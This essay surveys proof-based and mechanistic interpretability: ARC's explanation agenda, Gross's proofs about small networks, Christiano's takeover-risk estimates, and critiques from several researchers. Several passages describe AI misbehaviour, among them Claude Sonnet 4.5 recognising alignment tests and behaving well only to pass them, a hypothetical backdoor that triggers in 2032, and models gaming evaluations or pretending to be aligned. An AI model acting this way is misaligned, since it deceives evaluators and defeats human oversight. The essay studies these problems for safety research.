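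Winer trusts such samples because nothing has optimized the world's data to fool us. This is reasonable for homework requests, but less convincing for prompts from people deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, since they optimize their inputs and will change them once a model is released. A guarantee for those prompts would have to cover every input in some class, however unlikely.

### A definition of harmless

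A theorem needs an exact definition of the property it proves, which exists for accuracy on max-of-four but not for "harmless." Winer says that ARC's methods would also need a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, and he considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He favors a definition based on what users would approve of after learning more. That definition would have to distinguish outputs that make the world better from those that merely convince the user it is better, which he regards as a hard technical problem.

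### Finding the explanation and the proof

Gross and colleagues worked out their proofs by hand. For a frontier model, AI systems would have to do most of this work, and its steps require different skills.

Finding out what the network computes is open-ended research, since nobody knows beforehand what form the answer will take. Designing the computation C means deciding what to calculate exactly and how to split the inputs into cases. This is also partly research, although the resulting bound gives immediate feedback. Proving that C gives a valid bound for any weights is mathematics with a precise goal. Writing that proof in a proof assistant and verifying the code for C are tasks that a computer can check line by line.

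AI systems are already very good at the mathematical steps. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof helped reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Gross explained on AXRP that it wrote its proofs in Lean, which checked them. By December 2026, an OpenAI model had produced a research result, the counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture about sampling, and Lean verified that too.

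Proofs about software are usually less ingenious than this but much longer. Gross told AXRP in early 2025 that they are 10 to 100 times as long as the code, and that the best models could already write routine ones. He was more worried about the proof assistants, which can slow down drastically as proofs grow. In one case from his PhD thesis, checking a proof would have taken over 4,000 millennia. He thought the slowdown was fixable, because by his estimate at most two performance engineers had worked on Coq, one of the main proof assistants, in about 40 years.

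The research steps are harder to automate, because a proof assistant can check a proof but can't come up with an explanation of a network. On AXRP, Filan raised the idea of training an AI system to find short proofs with tight bounds. The system would have a score to improve, and a proof checker would reject any bound that its proof didn't establish. But the system would still have to discover the mechanism that makes a short proof possible.

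Filan also worried that he might read such a proof and feel that he had learned nothing. Gross replied that a short enough proof would at least show that an explanation exists. He was optimistic that the remaining problem would be translating the mathematics into terms that people can follow.

Crosscoders might reduce the need for research, because ordinary training finds the features. Once there is a procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, it should work for any model that has a crosscoder. Training can also make the features easier to use. When the crosscoder team penalized interactions, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of the performance achieved with all the features, compared with 10% without the penalty. Accuracy fell by a similar amount across models whose sizes differed by a factor of about 1,000, although all were small by current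 standards. The bounds for a whole model are still vacuous, and finding a better way to divide up the error is an open-ended research problem.

### Smaller targets

A proof about one component or one behavior would avoid some of these difficulties. Verifiers can already bound the error in a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2, and Somani proved that a three-connection circuit closes quotation marks correctly on 1,280 prompts.

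Gross is skeptical of explanations that cover a small part of a model on a small part of its data. He told AXRP that running such an explanation often takes about as much compute as brute force on the same examples, so it compresses very little. This is true of Somani's proof. Ladner and Althoff add that a stand-in for a layer can match it closely and still have no feature for something unsafe, so nobody reading the features would notice it.

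Gross's objection doesn't apply to a narrow claim about many inputs. One such claim would be that when "Marie" appears at two given positions in a text of 1,000 tokens, a particular attention head gives most of its attention to the token after the first "Marie." The other 998 tokens could be anything except "Marie," so the claim would cover about 10⁴⁹⁹⁰ texts, and no one could prove it without a real explanation of the head. The claim can also be defined exactly, without specifying a distribution of real prompts.

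A guarantee about one narrow behavior can also rule out other problems. Gross's example is a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print." Anyone who could run their own code in the browser could make it print, so the proof also shows that no one can run their own code in it. Showing only that unwanted printing is very rare would not rule this out.

That example is about ordinary software, which Gross thinks is a better target than a language model when people need guarantees. He would have the model write a program for the task and prove the program correct, instead of proving anything about the model. Filan objected that people still do many critical jobs, such as landing planes and directing air traffic, because it's hard to write a program that does them well. Gross agreed that some of these jobs may need a more complicated system, which he would first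 simplify or have an AI rebuild on the same principles in a form that is easier to verify.

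## Whether proof-grade interpretability is worth pursuing

Few researchers expect a proof about a frontier model soon. Researchers disagree about whether to keep working toward one or put the effort elsewhere, and they often conflate three separate bets when they argue about it.

| Bet | What success would provide | Who has to understand the explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict proofs | A guarantee about the network | Whoever writes the proof, a person or an AI system | Worst-case errors make the bounds vacuous |
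| Mechanistic estimates | A prediction at least as good as sampling, which can be wrong | Nobody | Explanations may be too hard to find |
| Ambitious informal understanding | An account people can use to find faults and predict behavior | People | Networks may contain too much detail |

An objection to one bet may not affect the others. For example, if no person could ever grasp a complete explanation of a language model, that would be a problem for informal understanding, but it may not be one for ARC, which expects only an algorithm to read its explanations.

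### Tests that a model can recognize

One argument for studying a network's internals is that its behavior in tests may differ from its behavior in use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior in alignment tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well to pass them. An interpretability team then subtracted a *steering vector*, a direction in the activations associated with being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%.

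The case shows that behavioral tests can fail, but not that anyone needs a complete explanation. The team understood very little of what was happening in the model, yet the steering vector it derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which had taken the field years of work.

But a partial tool leaves doubt about its results. Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but a full account of the mechanism would settle the question.

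### Failures too rare to sample

A complete explanation might also help developers train a model against failures that never appear in testing. The Alignment Research Center starts from a simple scheme in which developers build a catastrophe detector, such as a group of GPT-5-level models that investigate each output at length. They then train one system to find inputs that set off the detector, while training the main model not to set it off.

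This can only penalize failures that the search finds. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If nothing in training looks like 2032, the model never fails in training, but it might fail on every input once that year arrives.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an essay by a visiting physicist, gives a numerical example of the problem. Suppose tests can show that a model does something catastrophic on at most one input in a million. At 10 billion requests a day, that still allows 10,000 catastrophes a day. Like ARC, the essay proposes establishing a much lower rate by multiplying the probabilities of independent conditions. Its example uses three conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰.

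The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the three conditions are independent. If a single event can cause all three, the probability could be as high as 10⁻¹⁰, or 10²⁰ times the estimate. A model's plan to cause a catastrophe would be such an event. Winer therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are individually simple and unable to coordinate, but nobody knows how to do this for a trained language model.

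The evidence on rare events is mixed. ARC's algorithm estimates their probabilities well in wide random networks. According to a reply to the forum question *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline in earlier experiments on small language models, but these were only first experiments.

### Proofs as a benchmark

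Gross has a reason to work on proofs even if they never scale. He told AXRP that his project began as an attempt to prove things about networks, but proofs were so hard to get that it turned into a way of measuring explanations. He thinks the measurements are already useful, for instance because they suggest researchers should study nonlinear steps most closely.

The benchmark has worked on toy networks, where failed proofs revealed which shuffle networks didn't fit the explanation. For a large language model, though, every current explanation would lead to a vacuous bound, so the benchmark couldn't be used to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

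Other benchmarks already work on large models. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help predict a model's behavior. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviors, such as a coding mistake, and edited the prompts to see which changes made each behavior more or less common. Another AI system then predicted whether a given edit would change the behavior. Its predictions were no better when it could use a sparse autoencoder or one of two similar tools than when it was given only the transcript.

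Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviors were simple, and that anyone can check the answers by running the model. In practice, researchers use such tools where no answer is available. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never identified the causal link between them, which a mechanistic explanation is supposed to supply.

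Proofs are a stricter test, because a tool could correctly predict the effects of many prompt edits and still miss a rare failure. But checking such predictions can show that a tool is useless on a model of any size. Gross's argument therefore supports a modest proof program on toy networks, where proofs can distinguish between explanations, more strongly than a large one aimed at frontier models.

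### Christiano's estimates

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano explained why he had come back to lead the organization. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Training that penalizes bad behavior might only produce models that try harder to avoid penalties. If the methods break down, he expects that developers could delay for months or years rather than decades, and that immediate problems would overwhelm them. He therefore wants researchers to develop a backup now.

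One reply is that AI systems could soon do this research faster. Christiano worries that the systems' conceptual work may be optimized to look good, and that people won't be able to check it quickly enough. Still, ARC regretted spending a person-year on a conjecture that an AI model then refuted.

ARC's plan depends mainly on two assumptions: that good explanations exist, and that finding them is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. He estimates a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time, and he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

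That is a cut of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. If we ignore smaller benefits, it is the product of three numbers:

```
relative cut in risk = chance that ARC succeeds
                       × cut in risk if it succeeds
                       × share of the success due to working on it now
```

Christiano gives only the first number, 10%, so the other two must multiply to about 20% to give the 2%. For example, success might halve the risk, and the chance of success might be 6% without ARC's current work instead of 10%. The work would then add 4 percentage points to the chance of halving the risk, and half of 4% is 2%.

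Halving any of the three numbers halves the benefit, but people disagree most about the first, the chance of success. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the risk falls only to 19.96%, and if it is zero, the risk doesn't fall at all. The other two numbers can't exceed 100%, so higher estimates of them could increase the benefit at most fivefold.

The chance of success depends most on whether explanations are tractable to find. Suppose there is a 90% chance that explanations always exist and a 40% chance that finding them is tractable, which gives a 36% chance that both are true. If ARC's overall chance of success is 10%, it would succeed in about 28% of the cases where both are true, since it would still have to handle real-world data and finish in time. Proof that explanations always exist would raise the overall chance only to 11%. Proof that they are tractable to find would raise it to 25%, while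 proof that they aren't would reduce it to almost nothing.

Time could be as serious a constraint. In November, Christiano estimated that if AI development doesn't slow down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the same interview, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, which adds to the case for a backup.

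Christiano also sees a significant chance that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months. This reduces the expected time spent on the work, though it doesn't increase the benefit. For example, if a four-year program has a 90% chance of failure, and half of the failures become obvious and end the work after one year, the program lasts 2.65 years on average.

Christiano himself raises one of the main arguments against the project. He thinks it's fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle, but that a takeover might happen anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, helping developers apply them well could do more good than inventing a new method. He believes very few other options compete with ARC, but gives no similar estimate for any of them, so readers can't check the comparison.

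### What an explanation would have to contain

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he puts the chance that the ambitious version works at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. He admits that this may sound overconfident, and adds that with stakes this high, he would have been obliged to keep working there if he had put the chance any higher. His estimate is therefore partly a decision about his career, and his objections are more informative than the number. ARC supported him in writing them, and Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended them to readers.

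Matolcsi's greatest concern is that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, for reasons that lie in American history. An explanation has to assume such *empirical regularities*. But if it could also assume that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it would fail to detect a model that was only pretending to.

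He also worries about wasted effort. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation could use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory before reaching anything about deception.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC no longer expects to choose which behaviors to explain, and instead wants a single explanation to cover all the structure a network has learned. For a network that plays chess, this includes how much less likely it is to win after losing its queen. The estimator can use more computation to handle the remaining detail. For real-world data, ARC would take only simple facts as given, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves well wouldn't qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model.

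This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but it makes the plan depend even more on explaining networks completely. Christiano accepts that the answer moves the difficulty to the earlier steps, and ARC hasn't yet managed those steps for a network with 432 parameters.

Matolcsi doubts the first bet too. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nearly all mathematicians expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason and couldn't find one. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the reason.

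### Objections from commenters

Several readers of Christiano's announcement questioned whether explanations would be enough even if ARC found them. One argued that alignment isn't a property of a model. Whether an employee did what a manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager had misunderstood, and the effects on other people. These facts aren't in the employee's brain, and the equivalent facts about an AI system aren't in its weights. Formal methods can show that a system meets a specification, but not that the specification is the right one.

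This is probably the strongest general objection to formal verification for AI, and it applies to both proofs and estimates. The commenter acknowledges that it doesn't make them useless. Developers can still specify narrower properties, such as never taking an irreversible action without confirmation. Christiano told another commenter that ARC is starting with phenomena that have precise definitions, and that his ideas about the harder cases are far from complete.

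The second commenter also asked why a model that games behavioral tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations. Christiano answered that a score based on mechanism could distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one even if the two look identical on every training input, which a score based on behavior can't do, because it would include what the model would do on other inputs. In a separate exchange, he gave the example of chess, where ARC's estimator would never report that a model isn't trying to win, but its estimate of the chance of winning would drop in the games where the model isn't trying. His answer depends on an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, and ARC has yet to build one.

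Others asked whether the plan would work for AI systems that keep learning after release or interact with one another over long periods. Another warned that a very compressed explanation of how a model does something could help people build more efficient models. That would be a real downside of success, though it is less of a worry if explanations turn out to be as large as the networks.

### The case for partial understanding

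Neel Nanda helped discover the clock method for modular addition, but by late 2025 he and his team at Google DeepMind had given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal. In the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want.

His team first points to the lack of progress. Sparse autoencoders still have large errors, and when researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts often compensate and hide its role. Models now also use tools and produce long chains of reasoning, which makes them harder to explain. But partial understanding has already been useful, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also thinks very capable AI might arrive within two to five years and especially values work that will be useful by then.

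Nanda, Engels and colleagues want researchers to check their progress on concrete tasks. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reduce the error for a given number of active units, and concluded that this had taught them little about whether the autoencoders were useful. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks, where simpler methods often did better.

One commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories in advance, let alone within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that comparisons with simple baselines favor work that beats the baseline over work that produces understanding. The team partly agrees: it wants some researchers to keep pursuing basic science and describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several. But the team is arguing about where the next researcher would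 do the most good, and that argument supports at most a small proof program, not making proofs the field's main goal.

### Complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the most sweeping criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behavior to a paragraph. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They argue that over a decade of research has produced almost nothing of lasting value. In one project, researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

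They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and adjust those patterns directly. The steering vector used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one tool for doing this.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed them and they are closed and deterministic. It adds that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, so AI researchers shouldn't give up on neural networks. This is encouraging, but people design only the architecture and the training process, and training produces the part that needs explaining.

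The argument about length is strong against explanations meant for people to read, but much weaker against proofs and mechanistic estimates, which can be far longer than a paragraph. The argument about unusual cases doesn't apply to a valid proof, because anything the explanation leaves out lowers the bound.

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in its environment. This objection does apply to estimates, and it is almost the opposite of ARC's matching sampling principle. ARC's results show that running a network isn't always the most efficient method when the weights are random, but the question is still open for trained networks.

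### Gao's defense of ambition

Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends informal understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer hadn't thought to check. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

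Gao disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behavior of GPT-2 with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, or more than 1,500 separate channels, and left out the MLPs. His team can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison overstates the improvement, as Gao partly acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be simple while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

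He also concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as room for progress and suggests aiming for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018.

A commenter replied that full human understanding is impossible even for one question at a time, because being sure of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change it. The commenter also saw little difference between Gao's approach and the pragmatic one if Gao's goal is only to get more reliable answers than other methods give. Gao's position is easier to defend against this objection as a direction for research than as a promise of complete understanding.

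### Results that would change minds

ARC's clearest test is whether it can explain small trained networks. Christiano says explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Matolcsi would be extremely impressed by one method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and it would give him some hope for realistic models. A method that worked only for finding the second-largest number would impress him much less. Winer says continued failure to find good toy examples of learned structure would be "a huge red flag." Christiano is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

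One commenter on Christiano's post says an unpublished tool already calculates the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights. This claim calls for caution because the reported figure matches a sampled one to six decimal places. Random sampling would typically need about 180 billion runs to be that precise, so the two figures may come from the same inputs.

Strict proofs would look more promising if someone proved a useful bound for a network with several layers, using much less computation than brute force and no new handwritten argument. Researchers could also test proofs as a benchmark by comparing several explanations of the same small network to see whether those with tighter bounds better predict its behavior on new inputs. If they don't, the bounds may mostly measure how skilled people are at writing proofs.

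Nanda's team says it would welcome a complicated method that verifiably works on an important task. A mechanistic explanation could meet that standard by outperforming the transcript alone on the prompt-editing test from Karvonen and colleagues, which three existing tools failed to do. The case for the pragmatic position would also weaken if steering stopped working on models that recognize tests and no other simple method replaced it.

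Gao's program would gain support if the circuits in a model like GPT-1 passed full causal scrubbing, and not only for behaviors researchers picked because they looked simple. To persuade Hendrycks and Hiscott, explanations would need to predict how a model behaves in unusual cases. Gao's team provided one small example when they used a weight-sparse circuit to predict a model's mistake on very long lists.
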